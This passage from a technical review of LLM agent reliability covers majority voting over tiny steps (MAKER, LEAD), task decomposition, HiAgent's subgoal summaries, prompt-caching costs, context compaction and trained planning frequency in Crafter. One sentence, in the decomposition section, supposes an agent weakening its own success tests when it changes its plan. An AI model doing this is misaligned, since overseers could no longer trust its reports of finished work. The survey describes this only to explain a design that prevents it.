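Suppose each vote is right with probability p and is independent of the others. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same answer. Take a vote with k = 3 that goes right, wrong, right, right, right. Its probability is p⁴(1 − p). Now swap every vote, so that the wrong answer wins. The probability becomes (1 − p)⁴p, and the original sequence is (p/(1 − p))³ times as likely. The ratio is the same for every such pair of sequences, because the winner always has exactly three more votes than the loser. For any lead k, therefore,

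P(right answer wins) / P(wrong answer wins) = (p/(1 − p))ᵏ

The two probabilities add up to 1, so a step succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and the whole task succeeds with that probability to the power s. The average number of votes per step is about k/(2p − 1), because each vote increases the right answer's lead by 2p − 1 on average.

The table applies these formulas to the 20-disk puzzle with p = 0.99.

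| Lead needed (k) | Wrong decision on a step | Whole task succeeds | Votes per step | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | almost never | 1 | 1.0 million |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | almost never | 2.0 | 2.1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.1 | 3.2 million |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 | 4.3 million |

Raising k by one makes wrong decisions about 99 times rarer. A task 99 times as long would therefore need only about one more vote per step to be equally reliable.

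The formulas also give the reason MAKER makes only one move per call. If each call makes m moves, a vote is right only if all m moves are right. With the same lead, the cost of the task then grows in proportion to 1/pᵐ⁻¹. At p = 0.99, the task costs 2.7 times as much with 100 moves per call as with one, and about 23,000 times as much with 1,000.

This calculation assumes that a call's cost is proportional to the number of moves it makes. But every call also has to read the instructions. If that costs as much as working out one move, the cost per move is proportional to

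(1 + 1/m) / pᵐ⁻¹

At p = 0.99, the cost is lowest at about ten moves per call, where it is 40% lower than with one move per call. The best number may be smaller in practice, since models can make more mistakes as their context grows.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested several models on a sample of moves before choosing one. The reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors, but the non-reasoning model gpt-4.1-mini was much cheaper for the whole task. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper still, but they found the service hosting it less reliable. They chose gpt-4.1-mini with k = 3. Its error rate on short answers was around 1 in 1,000, which by the formula gives about a 99.9% chance of completing the puzzle.

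MAKER made every move correctly, and nearly all the votes ended after three valid answers. The hardest step, 10,241, took 18. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top. At that step, one peg's list began with disk 14 and ended with disk 2, so disk 2 was on top. The wrong answers treated disk 14 as the top one and moved disk 13 onto it. They differed on the new position, which split the wrong votes and helped the right answer win.

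Errors like this are not independent. If they were, then at an error rate of 1 in 1,000 the first two votes would both be wrong on about one step in the whole puzzle. When the researchers included long and badly formatted answers, both votes were wrong far more often. Discarding those answers made shared errors less common, which mattered more than the small improvement in the average error rate. In an earlier check on 10,000 steps, two runs of the model had no errors in common. That rules out strong correlation but not weak correlation, because independent errors at this rate would coincide on an average of only about 0.01 steps in a sample that size.

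### What voting costs in time

The votes on one move can run in parallel, so they triple the number of calls without tripling the elapsed time. The moves have to run in sequence, because each one starts from the position the last one produced. The shortest answers had 256 tokens, so at 100 tokens a second, just over a million answers in sequence would take at least 31 days.

The researchers probably didn't have to wait that long. The rule determines the correct position before every move, so they could compute the positions in advance and send many moves to the model at once. They did this when estimating error rates, and their description of the full run as rounds of voting on all the undecided steps suggests that they did it there too. An agent on a website can't do this, because it doesn't know what the next page will contain.

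Taking votes one at a time can save calls. *EMS* (2026) describes a method that stops as soon as the remaining votes can't change the majority. But voting one at a time takes longer when the calls could have run in parallel. MAKER needs at least three votes, so it requests three together and requests more only if they disagree.

### When every vote makes the same mistake

Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right and the wrong votes all agree, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a correct decision to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten reduces it to under 2%.

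Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which n red and n blue checkers on a line have to swap sides. It takes only (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 168 with 12 checkers a side. They supplied the strategy, asked for one move per call and required a lead of three votes, but did not discard suspicious answers as MAKER does. Most moves were easy for o4-mini, but it got a few wrong more than half the time, usually because it left out a checker when copying a long row of the same colour.

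The paper's own method, LEAD, first takes n votes on the next move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they don't, the model writes out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it. LEAD rejects any sequence that contradicts a move already made, then uses the remaining sequences to vote on the next move. This works because the model may get a move right after a few easier ones even if it gets that move wrong at the start of an answer.

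| Checkers per side | Moves | Voting: success | LEAD: success | Voting: tokens | LEAD: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% | 0.97 million | 3.77 million |
| 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% | 1.27 million | 5.60 million |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% | 1.50 million | 6.98 million |

LEAD is more reliable than voting but doesn't always use fewer tokens. If a program checks each solution and failed attempts can be restarted, voting uses about 1.3 million tokens per success with 11 checkers a side, while LEAD uses 3.8 million. With 12 a side, voting uses about 7.9 million and LEAD about 10 million. With 13, voting never succeeds.

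Checking the length of the line might have fixed much of the problem. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that discarding suspicious answers would catch consistent errors, but the error they saw most often was a missing checker, which makes the line too short. A program could reject such lines, just as MAKER's program rejects positions with missing disks. This check would not catch an illegal move that leaves the right number of pieces on the board.

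Like MAKER, *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) votes on very small actions and assumes that errors are independent, in its case because each call uses a different random seed. But changing the seed doesn't correct a misunderstanding the model has learned. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) warns that agents with correlated errors can agree on a wrong answer, and proposes comparing the evidence at the point where their reasoning diverges. Using different models may also help, since the hard moves on Checkers Jumping differed a good deal from one model to another.

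### Finding the division

MAKER's result shows that a model can follow a known rule for a very large number of steps, but not that it can find the rule or divide up a task that has no obvious smallest step. A model could also solve Towers of Hanoi by writing a short program. Brooker (2025) made this point in *LLMs as Parts of Systems*, three months before MAKER, by asking a coding agent to build a game of the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues accept that code can solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether model calls could stay reliable over many steps.

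The MAKER paper also tests a version in which the model works out how to split the task, using multiplication problems. One call splits a problem into two simpler ones and describes how to combine the answers. Other calls vote on the best of several proposed splits, and the process repeats on each part, up to a fixed depth. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly every time and two six-digit numbers about 95% of the time. This goes further than following a supplied rule, though multiplication still has well-known ways to split it and one correct answer.

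*OneDayAgent* (2026) handles everyday requests, which are less tidy, by having a model turn each one into an ordered list of subtasks. Each subtask receives the results so far but not the full record of earlier actions, and a final call combines the answers. The harness also keeps the original request, which could help catch a requirement that the list left out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also fixes the tests for success before work begins, so that the agent can't weaken them when it changes its plan. It points out that a simple fixed workflow is sometimes the better choice.

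The right size for a subtask may depend on the model. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming by Example* (2026) studies systems in which one model divides a programming problem and a second model solves the parts. It argues that the first model should learn which parts the second can solve, instead of copying how people divided the problem. ADaPT finds out which parts are too hard when the executor fails at them. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) lists the best subtask size as an open question and suggests it may vary with model size.

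### The same work for one worker or five

Most comparisons change the model, the prompts and the tools along with the size of the subtasks. In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) kept the model and tools the same. The task was to work out the sales tax on a cross-border purchase in five stages: classify the goods, find the country whose rules apply, look up the rate, check for exemptions and decide whether the seller or the buyer pays the tax. A program assigned these stages to one, two, three or five workers, each with its own prompt. The last column of the table shows the median time divided by the accuracy.

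| Arrangement | Accuracy | Median time | Time per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct agent, no controlling program | 75.5% | 11.8 s | 15.6 s |
| One worker | 72% | 12.1 s | 16.8 s |
| Two workers | 83% | 15.8 s | 19.0 s |
| Three workers | 83% | 16.7 s | 20.1 s |
| Five workers | 77% | 18.4 s | 23.9 s |

Using two or three workers gave the highest accuracy, but the ReAct agent took the least time per correct answer. That speed advantage matters only if someone or something detects the wrong answers, and a business may not notice a tax error until much later. The study had only 40 cases, each repeated five times, and none of its four planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

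Dividing the task changed where errors occurred. With a single worker, choosing the wrong country was the first mistake in 23 of 56 wrong answers. With five workers, it was the first mistake in only 6 of 46, but 39 went wrong at the final stage, where one worker combined the others' results. When Santos replaced one stage's output with a wrong but correctly formatted record, performance fell most with the finest divisions. The record passed the controlling program's checks for completeness and consistency with the rule it cited, so the program didn't request another.

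## Subgoals as a way to shorten the context: HiAgent

An agent normally rereads the whole record of its task before every action, which is one reason late steps on OSWorld could take three times as long as early ones. Dividing the task into subgoals gives the agent points at which to shorten that record. For example, once it has opened the return form, it rarely needs to know which menus it tried on the way there.

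Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *HiAgent*, built a harness around this idea. The model writes a subgoal before it acts, and the context keeps every action and observation while the agent works on that subgoal. When the model decides that it is done, another call summarises what happened and judges whether the agent reached the subgoal. The harness then swaps the detail for the summary. After n subgoals, the context contains

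g₁, s₁, g₂, s₂, …, gₙ, sₙ, gₙ₊₁, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …

where each g is a subgoal and each s is its summary. The actions a and observations o belong only to the current subgoal. If the model needs the detail of subgoal 3 again, it can use the action "retrieve(3)", and the harness puts the full record back. Unlike SGO, HiAgent has no list written in advance, because the model chooses each subgoal when the last one ends.

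### Changing a tyre

In the text game Tyreworld, the agent has to replace a flat tyre and put the old wheel and the tools in the boot. HiAgent's prompt includes a run in which the agent has finished four subgoals and is working on the fifth. The prompt omits the actions for the first four, so those in the middle column are inferred from the game's rules.

| Subgoal | Full record | HiAgent's context |
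|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the boot | Open boot: it is open | Boot is open |
| 2. Fetch the wrench | Fetch wrench: agent has it | Agent has wrench |
| 3. Loosen the nut | Loosen nut: it is loose | Nut is loose |
| 4. Fetch the jack and raise the hub | Fetch jack: agent has it. Raise hub: it is off the ground | Agent has jack, hub is raised |
| 5. Remove the wheel (current) | Undo nut: hub is unfastened. Remove wheel: agent has it | The same, in full |

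The summaries shorten the context only a little here because the agent made no mistakes. They shorten it more when the agent has tried several invalid actions or requested the game's long list of valid ones.

The fourth summary is also wrong. In this game the agent no longer has the jack once it has raised the hub, since the jack is holding up the car. An agent that relied on the summary might try to put the jack away too early.

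A second example in the prompt shows retrieval. The agent tries to loosen a nut called "nuts2", and the game rejects the action. The agent then sets a new subgoal, to examine the error. It retrieves the record of the failed subgoal, asks for the valid actions and finds that the nut is called "nuts1".

### What HiAgent gained

Hu and colleagues tested HiAgent with GPT-4-turbo on five text games, with a limit of 30 steps. The agent stacks blocks in Blocksworld, carries objects between rooms in Gripper, and mixes cocktails in Barman. Jericho is a set of adventure games. The baseline keeps the full history and writes no subgoals. The last column is calculated from the others.

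| Game | Success rate | Average steps | Context per step | Time per task | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 30% → 60% | 25.0 → 18.6 | −33% | −37% | −15% |
| Gripper | 50% → 50% | 25.2 → 24.8 | −50% | −30% | −28% |
| Tyreworld | 10% → 60% | 28.4 → 19.0 | −26% | −22% | +16% |
| Barman | 10% → 30% | 26.9 → 24.5 | −33% | −4% | +5% |
| Jericho | 5% → 10% | 26.6 → 26.2 | −33% | −4% | −3% |
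| Average | 21% → 42% | 26.4 → 22.6 | −35% | −19% | −5% |

HiAgent doubled the success rate in these games and also finished sooner. The time saved came mostly from taking fewer steps. Shortening the context by 35% made steps only about 5% faster overall, and in Tyreworld steps took longer, probably because the agent had more to write.

The average number of steps fell mainly because fewer attempts reached the 30-step limit. Tyreworld appears to have had ten tasks, judging by the percentages. If every failure used all 30 steps, the baseline's one success took 14 steps and HiAgent's six successes took about 12 on average.

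The success rates for single games are rough because there are so few tasks. But across all five games, a paired test gave p-values of 0.00002 for progress towards the goal and 0.0016 for the number of steps, so the overall gain is unlikely to be due to luck.

The researchers also tested partial versions on Tyreworld. Times are relative to the baseline.

| Version | Success rate | Average steps | Time per task |
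|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no subgoals | 10% | 28.4 | 100% |
| Full history, with subgoals | 40% | 22.8 | 106% |
| HiAgent | 60% | 19.0 | 78% |
| HiAgent without retrieval | 50% | 21.2 | 83% |
| HiAgent without written summaries | 30% | 24.2 | 95% |
| HiAgent without either | 30% | 26.2 | 94% |

Writing subgoals accounts for 30 of the 50 points gained, and hiding old detail accounts for the other 20. The version without written summaries, which kept only the last observation from each finished subgoal, did no better than keeping everything. The evidence that retrieval helps is weak, since without it the agent completed only one fewer task and its average progress rose slightly.

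A shorter context may help even in a game of 30 steps. Hu and colleagues found that after step 20 in Blocksworld, fewer than 10% of the baseline's actions were valid, compared with more than 80% of HiAgent's. They attribute this to the long history. Some of the gap could have another cause, because an agent still playing after step 20 is usually already stuck. Newer models cope better with long contexts than GPT-4-turbo did, so they would probably gain less from shortening them.

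### How the reading adds up

Suppose each step adds t tokens to the context. The agent reads t tokens at the first step, 2t at the second and so on, so over n steps it reads

t × n(n + 1)/2

If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads a total of 820,000 tokens over 40 steps, although the final record is 40,000 tokens long. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total.

Now divide the task into K subgoals of m steps each and replace each finished one with a summary of s tokens. The total becomes

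t × n(m + 1)/2 + s × n(K − 1)/2

The first part is the detail of the current subgoal, and the second is the earlier summaries. With four subgoals of ten steps each and 200-token summaries, the two parts add up to 220,000 + 12,000 = 232,000 tokens, or 72% less. The three calls that write the summaries add 10,000 tokens of detail each, for a total of 262,000.

Shorter subgoals would reduce the amount of reading further. By the formula, the agent reads least with about √(sn/t) steps per subgoal, or roughly three in this example. But that would require a dozen or more summaries, each of which takes time to write and may leave something out.

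HiAgent shortened the context by only 35% in tests, perhaps because an observation in these games is often a single sentence, which a summary can't shorten much. A summary can cut far more from a web page or a long file.

### What caching changes

The counts so far treat all tokens equally, but cached tokens are much cheaper. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* page lists prices per million tokens of $8 for ordinary input, $10 for input that the server writes to the cache, and $0.20 for input it reads from the cache. The table applies these prices to the 40-step example. It includes the cost of writing the summaries ($40 per million tokens) but not the cost of writing the actions, which is the same in every row.

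| Method | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | $6.56 | $0.56 |
| Subgoal summaries, written in a separate call | $2.12 | $0.71 |
| Subgoal summaries, written in the same conversation | $2.12 | $0.47 |

Summaries cut the cost by two-thirds without caching, but with caching, HiAgent's design costs more than keeping the full history. Its summary call begins with different instructions, so the server has to process the detail again at full price. The harness could instead add the summary request to the end of the existing conversation, where the detail is already cached. Summaries would then be cheaper than the full history, but only by nine cents.

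The result depends on the discount for cached tokens. Anthropic charges a tenth of the ordinary price for them on most of its models, but a fortieth on Fable 5.2. At a tenth, even the separate calls would save money.

Caching also reduces the time that a shorter context saves. Lumer and colleagues note that OpenAI's automatic caching covers GPT-4o and newer models, so HiAgent's timings with GPT-4-turbo probably include the time to reprocess the whole context on each call. With a good cache, shortening the context would save little time, while writing the three summaries would take about six seconds.

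A cache can be reused only up to the first change in the history, so where the harness edits matters as much as how much it removes. HiAgent replaces the most recent part of the history, so hardly any text after the edit has to be processed again. Retrieval requires more reprocessing because it puts detail back in the middle.

Cutting from the beginning is worse. If the agent in the example kept only its latest 12 steps, the start of its history would change at every step from the thirteenth onwards. It would read far fewer tokens, but nearly all at full price. The total would be about $2.82, five times the cost of keeping everything.

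Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Cache Engineering for Agents*, using the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 100 tasks. Keeping only the latest 12 rounds of tool results cost 1.85 times as much as keeping the full history. Summarising whenever the context reached 48,000 tokens cut the cost by about 7% but lowered accuracy by five percentage points.

Their alternative leaves the text unchanged and has the server ignore its stored results for old tool output, so the server can keep using the rest of the cache. Across three models and four benchmarks, this cost 27.7% less than summarising at a threshold and scored 1.7 points higher. It also made the slowest requests about 1.5 times as fast. But it needs a modified server, so developers who rent a model through an ordinary interface can't use it.

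### What a summary can lose

Suppose the agent returning the shoes opens the order and sees that the customer paid half with a gift card. The summary of this first subgoal is "The order is open". Ten steps later, the agent has to choose how the shop should refund the money, and the detail about the gift card is no longer in its context. It could retrieve the full steps of the first subgoal, but the summary gives it no reason to.

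According to *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the main weakness of summaries is that when one is mostly right, the model treats it as complete and doesn't go back to check. Summarizing earlier summaries makes the problem worse.

Their method uses a program to cut text rather than a model to rewrite it. When the context reaches a set limit, the program removes tool results longer than 500 characters and shortens each tool call to its name and main arguments. It keeps the task description and the latest turns in full. The agent can still see that it read a file and that the contents are gone, so it can read the file again. At the next cut, the program discards the previous shortened block.

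The table shows results for Kimi K2.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. With the full history, the model solved 59.2% of tasks at $0.40 each.

| Context limit | Summaries | CliffCompaction |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 58.4%, $0.24 | 61.4%, $0.24 |
| 16,000 tokens | 55.5%, $0.26 | 61.4%, $0.19 |
| 8,000 tokens | 43.0%, $0.60 | 50.0%, $0.25 |

At the smallest limit, summaries cost more than keeping everything and solved far fewer tasks. Some of the other differences are within the variation between runs. The method also suits coding particularly well, since a file usually stays where it was. A web page may have changed by the time the agent repeats a tool call, whereas HiAgent's harness stores what the agent originally saw.

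The general-purpose agent Manus combines the two approaches. Its chief scientist, Ji (2025), argues in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* that any irreversible cut is a risk, because nobody can reliably predict which observation will matter ten steps later. Manus first removes only what it can recover, such as the text of a web page whose address stays in the context. If that doesn't free enough space, it writes a summary, sometimes after saving the whole record to a file it can search. The model summarizes by filling in a form with fields such as the user's goal and the files it has changed, because free-form summaries were less stable.

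Ji also recommends leaving failed actions in the context, because a model that can see its mistake is less likely to repeat it. HiAgent removes them when the subgoal ends. Its summary prompt instructs the model to give the reason if no action was valid. But when a subgoal succeeds on the fourth try, the summary may omit the first three.

### Passing on only the results

*OneDayAgent* separates subtasks more strictly. Each one passes on only a short answer and a list of the files it produced, with no summary of its actions. In one task, the agent had to revise a presentation about the language of flowers. The first subtask collected text and images, and the second failed to edit the slides because of a file error. A final check found that the presentation was missing, and a repair stage made it from the material the first subtask had saved.

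The researchers tested the parts of this design with GLM-5.2 on 104 everyday tasks:

| Version | Score | Time per task | Tool calls | Tasks scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither subtasks nor final check | 0.771 | 27.6 min | 28.4 | 9 |
| Subtasks only | 0.804 | 38.1 min | 45.7 | 3 |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 min | 29.3 | 2 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 min | 51.6 | 5 |

Subtasks added 3.3 points and made each task take 38% longer. The final check alone added as much and took two extra minutes. Here, a shorter context for each subtask didn't save time overall, because the agent made 61% more tool calls. It may have worked more thoroughly on each part, or repeated work whose details it could no longer see.

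All four versions could also summarise old text when the context was nearly full, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a shorter context. The full version did this in 35 of the 104 tasks. Tasks with more rounds of summarising did not score noticeably lower, but this is only weak evidence that summarising did no harm, because the tasks also differed in many other ways.

### The to-do list at the end of the context

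A model can also lose track of a plan that is still in its context if the context is long. In July 2025, a typical Manus task took about 50 tool calls, and Ji was concerned that the model would drift from a goal it had read so much earlier. The agent therefore kept a file called todo.md and rewrote it as it finished each item. Each rewrite put the current plan at the end of the context, so the model had always read it recently. The earlier text didn't change, so the cache stayed intact.

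In October 2025, Ji estimated that perhaps a third of the agent's actions in some tasks that spring had been updates to the list (*Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*). In a task of 50 actions, that would be about 17 updates, leaving 33 actions for the work itself. A later article about the talk, *Context Engineering for AI Agents: Part 2* (2025), puts the waste at about 30% of tokens, but Ji's estimate was of actions. The two shares may differ, because an update to a short list may use fewer tokens than an action that writes a report.

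Ji said the file still gave good results, but Manus had replaced it with a separate planning agent that the main agent calls as a tool. The planner can run on a different model and review the work from outside. But it can't reuse the main agent's cache, so having it read the full history costs full price. The change therefore saves most when the main agent calls the planner only occasionally.

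## How often to plan: agents trained to decide in Crafter

Manus's agent spent up to a third of its actions updating a to-do list, which its developers came to see as wasteful. AdaPlan, however, did best when it revised its plan at every step. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) used two games to measure how often an agent should plan, then trained a small model to decide at each step whether to plan.

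### Two games that wait

In the first game, Partially Observable Graph Search (POGS), the agent moves along the links in a network of numbered points to reach a target. It sees only the links near its current position, so it often runs into dead ends. The researchers counted how often it returned to the point it had left two steps earlier, which they call backtracking.

The second game, Crafter, is a survival game modelled on Minecraft. The agent reads a description of its surroundings and chooses among 17 actions to gather materials, make tools and fight off monsters. The game itself checks whether the agent has reached each of 22 milestones, called achievements. According to the research group Epoch AI, a Crafter score on the benchmark the researchers used to run the game is the share of these milestones achieved. A score of 0.5 would mean 11 of the 22.

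The agent's context holds only its latest 16 observations and its current plan. When the agent writes a new plan, the harness deletes the old one.

### What a new plan has to be worth

At each step, the model writes either an action alone or a plan followed by an action. If d is 1 when it writes a plan and 0 when it doesn't, then

plan at step t = a new plan if d = 1, or the plan from step t − 1 if d = 0

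The benefit of writing a new plan is the planning advantage:

A = expected value of [V(new plan) − V(old plan)]

Here V is the total reward the agent can expect from now on if it follows that plan. The formula takes an average because the model might write a good plan or a bad one. Suppose the agent planned a trip to some iron two steps ago, and nothing has happened since. A new plan would add almost nothing. If a zombie then blocks the way, the old plan loses much of its value, and the advantage of a new one rises.

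The cost has three parts:

C = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

The token cost is the plan's length multiplied by a price per token. The latency cost is whatever the agent loses while it is busy writing. The last part, instability, is the harm done by changing plans too often. Paglieri and colleagues model it as

C_noise = k × f × (1 − Q)

where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k sets the size of the effect. If every plan were perfect (Q = 1), frequent replanning would do no harm. With poor plans, each rewrite can send the agent off in a new direction before it has finished what it was doing.

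The agent should plan when A is greater than C. It never calculates either, but training can teach it to behave roughly as if it did.

Both games pause while the model writes, so an agent that took a minute over each plan would score the same as one that took a second. The study therefore measures the tokens that planning uses and the instability it causes, but not the effect of latency.

A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why the best frequency might lie in the middle. Suppose a new plan costs C, and each step since the last plan adds a loss of h because the plan is getting out of date. An agent that plans every n steps loses, per step,

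C/n + h(n − 1)/2

The loss per step is lowest when n = √(2C/h). If making a plan causes eight times as much loss as the plan ageing by one step (C = 8h), the agent should plan every four steps, which loses 3.5h per step. Planning at every step loses 8h per step, as does planning every 16 steps. The best interval is longer when making a plan causes more loss and shorter when the world changes faster.

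### Planning at fixed intervals

The researchers first told Llama 3.3 70B, without further training, to plan every 1, 2, 4, 8 or more steps, or never, and ran each version on 100 generated games. Intermediate frequencies did best in both environments. The table gives three of the Crafter results. The third column converts the score into achievements, and the last shows how long the model would take to write its text at 100 tokens a second.

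| Planning | Score | Achievements | Output tokens | Writing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 7.5 | 560 | 6 s |
| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 8.3 | 11,511 | 115 s |
| Every step | 0.349 | 7.7 | 38,836 | 388 s |

Agents that planned every four steps earned less than one extra achievement but used about 20 times as many tokens. Agents that planned at every step used more than three times as many tokens as that and lost most of the gain.

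In POGS, the agent that planned at every step backtracked most and succeeded less often than agents that planned at moderate intervals. The researchers conclude that it kept changing its plan. Agents that never planned also backtracked a lot, so a plan seems to reduce backtracking as long as the agent keeps it for a while. Frequent planning also lengthens the context and adds to overthinking, and both may also contribute to the lower success rate.

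Paglieri and colleagues treat planning at every step as equivalent to ReAct, but they prompted the model each time for a high-level plan for completing the whole task, not a brief thought. Their experiment is therefore better evidence against rewriting the whole strategy at every step than against thinking before every action. Frequent updates may have helped AdaPlan because it kept the completed part of its plan when it revised the rest, and its model had practised doing this.

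The best frequency also varied with the model. Llama 3.1 8B got sharply worse at Crafter as it planned more. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model tested, did worse on Crafter when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the tags around its plans with those it had learned to use for reasoning. The researchers see a "Goldilocks" frequency in every environment, but on POGS Gemini did best when it planned once at the start or not at all. They suggest that the game was too easy for Gemini to need plans.

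Instead of setting a fixed interval, the researchers tried asking the models to "plan only when necessary". They found this unreliable because the models tended to plan either at every step or never.

### Training in two stages

The smaller Llama 3.1 8B therefore had to learn when to plan from examples. Llama 3.3 70B played 1,024 games of Crafter, planning at intervals that varied between games from 2 to 12 steps. It received 16 different planning prompts, including one to identify the next milestone and another to identify missing information. The small model learned to imitate records of these games, including when the larger model planned and when it acted without planning.

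In the second stage, the small model played the game itself, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward its achievements. They had tried penalizing agents for planning too often and for long or invalid answers, but the agents often stopped planning altogether, so the researchers trained the main agent without a penalty for the tokens it used. It still learned to plan less often and more briefly, presumably because that helped it score.

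To test each stage, the researchers also trained models without the imitation stage and models that never planned:

| Training of the 8B model | Score without plans | Score choosing when to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Both | 0.298 | 0.387 |

Without the imitation stage, the agent that could plan wrote an average of 10,819 tokens and scored lower than the one that only acted. After both stages, the agent that could plan wrote 1,714 tokens and earned about two more achievements than the one that couldn't.

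The models trained without plans may have had an unfair disadvantage. They imitated the same games with the plans deleted, so they had to copy actions without seeing the reasons for them. Actions from a teacher that never planned would have made more sense on their own, and the 70B model scored 0.343 when it played without planning. The comparison shows that deleting plans from the training examples hurts performance, but it may exaggerate how much an agent needs plans.

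The trained 8B agent also slightly outscored the untrained 70B model at its best planning frequency, 0.387 to 0.379, with 85% fewer tokens. The gap is less than a fifth of an achievement, so the two scores are about equal. The reduction in tokens is much more convincing, though only the 8B model was trained on the game.

Learning when to plan also depended on the training settings. The researchers used a penalty to keep the model close to the version it started from. In a separate test with a weak penalty, the agent planned only once, at the start of the game.

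### Most plans remain unfinished

GPT-5 mini judged the agent's plans from records of 100 games. After reinforcement learning, the agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps, up from 16%. The judge rated 41% of its new plans as justified, up from 35%.

These two percentages can overlap, because the judge was told to accept a new plan if the previous one was complete or if something unexpected had happened. If both are percentages of the same set of plans, between 39% and 59% were neither completed nor replaced for a good reason. The 15-step limit makes the agent look somewhat worse than it was. Its plans lasted a median of 14 steps, so many ran past the limit and could not count as completed.

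In one game, the agent planned to collect iron and make an iron pickaxe, and the plan mentioned the furnace this requires. The agent collected the iron, then tried to make the pickaxe without checking for a furnace, and none was within reach. Replanning more often might not have helped, because the plan was sound.

### Charging for each word of a plan

The researchers also trained agents with a penalty of either 0.001 or 0.005 points for each planning token. If an achievement earns one point, a 100-token plan loses the agent 0.1 points at the lower penalty and 0.5 points at the higher one. The agents wrote fewer and shorter plans, but their scores hardly changed.

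Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned to do much of the planning without writing it down. If so, written plans, like MiRA's milestones, may be more useful during training than afterwards.

Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, saw the same shift in agents that don't use language models. Their agent could react at once or call a planner. Reacting cost one unit of time per action, and a plan of k actions cost

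k + αk

units, where αk is the time spent planning. With α = 0.5, an agent that had learned when to plan finished sooner than any fixed strategy in five navigation and movement tasks. In the box-pushing task, it took 24 units on average, and the best fixed strategy took 45. The agent chose partly by how much four copies of its fast controller disagreed, a sign that the situation was unfamiliar.

When the fast controller also learned from the planner's actions, the agent gradually stopped planning. This supports the idea that practice can make planning unnecessary, at least when similar situations recur. Planning time counted against the agent, but the environments did not change while it planned, so no plan was out of date by the time it was ready.

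### Steering with written plans

Paglieri and colleagues argue that written plans are worth keeping, even if agents can manage with hardly any, because they let people understand and direct the agent. In their experiments, a person replaced the agent's plans with new ones. The person first sent the agent east to look for iron, then told it where to put a crafting table and to place a furnace close to the table, a step that had gone wrong earlier. The last plan was to make an iron pickaxe and go east to collect a diamond. The agent did so and completed the game, which it had never done alone.

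The fully trained agent followed such plans more reliably than the original model or the one trained only to imitate examples. But the successful game came after about 20 attempts, and the researchers don't give a success rate. The person also contributed knowledge of the game, so the result is stronger evidence that the agent can carry out a good plan than that it can work well with any user.

The argument that plans let people control the agent is also separate from how often the agent should write them, because an agent could read a person's plan without writing its own. The paper does not test whether the agents trained to write fewer plans still followed human ones. For people trying to understand the agent, its plans are only a rough guide to what it will do, because it completes one in five of them.

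### Planning again only when something goes wrong

Studies with newer models have mostly compared planning in advance with deciding at every step. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and two other models on about 3,000 questions that required looking up facts, such as whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. One version of the agent worked step by step, like ReAct. The other planned all its tool calls in advance and replanned only if one failed, much as ADaPT divides a task only after a failure.

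The researchers found no evidence that the step-by-step version was more accurate, and it used two to three times as many tokens. This held for longer chains of calls and for questions with several branches. These results favor planning much more than those of Afoud and Wu, whose agent carried a wrong answer from one item of its plan to the next. Otani and colleagues' agent could recover when a tool returned nothing, and in the main tests the tools also tolerated imprecise search terms. But a plausible wrong answer from a tool doesn't trigger a new plan. The facts also stayed the same while the agent worked, so it had little reason to replan.

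When part of the world is hidden, a long plan has to rely on guesses. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that made such plans with agents that planned only as far as they could see. Across three models and two environments, both kinds reached similar accuracy. The agents that planned only as far as they could see made fewer failed attempts but needed more model calls. The extra calls are easier to justify if a failure does harm, as when an agent returns the wrong pair of shoes.

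An agent can also replan when something unexpected happens. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that replans when its partner does something it didn't expect. It usually replanned only a few times per game. Agents that replanned every ten steps, or whenever the partner finished something, typically made tens of new plans or more than a hundred, and earned about the same reward.

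A new plan is hard to judge by how it looks. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents wrote new plans after exploring a website. The share of steps that matched a human plan fell from 79.6% to 65.0%, but the agents completed more of their subgoals, probably because the new plans reflected what was on the site.

Frequent planning sometimes helps. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026) reports that, for agents that don't use language models, planning at every step beat planning every five steps by about 20% on average. Most of that difference came from a few cases, and in most experiments planning every five steps did little harm.

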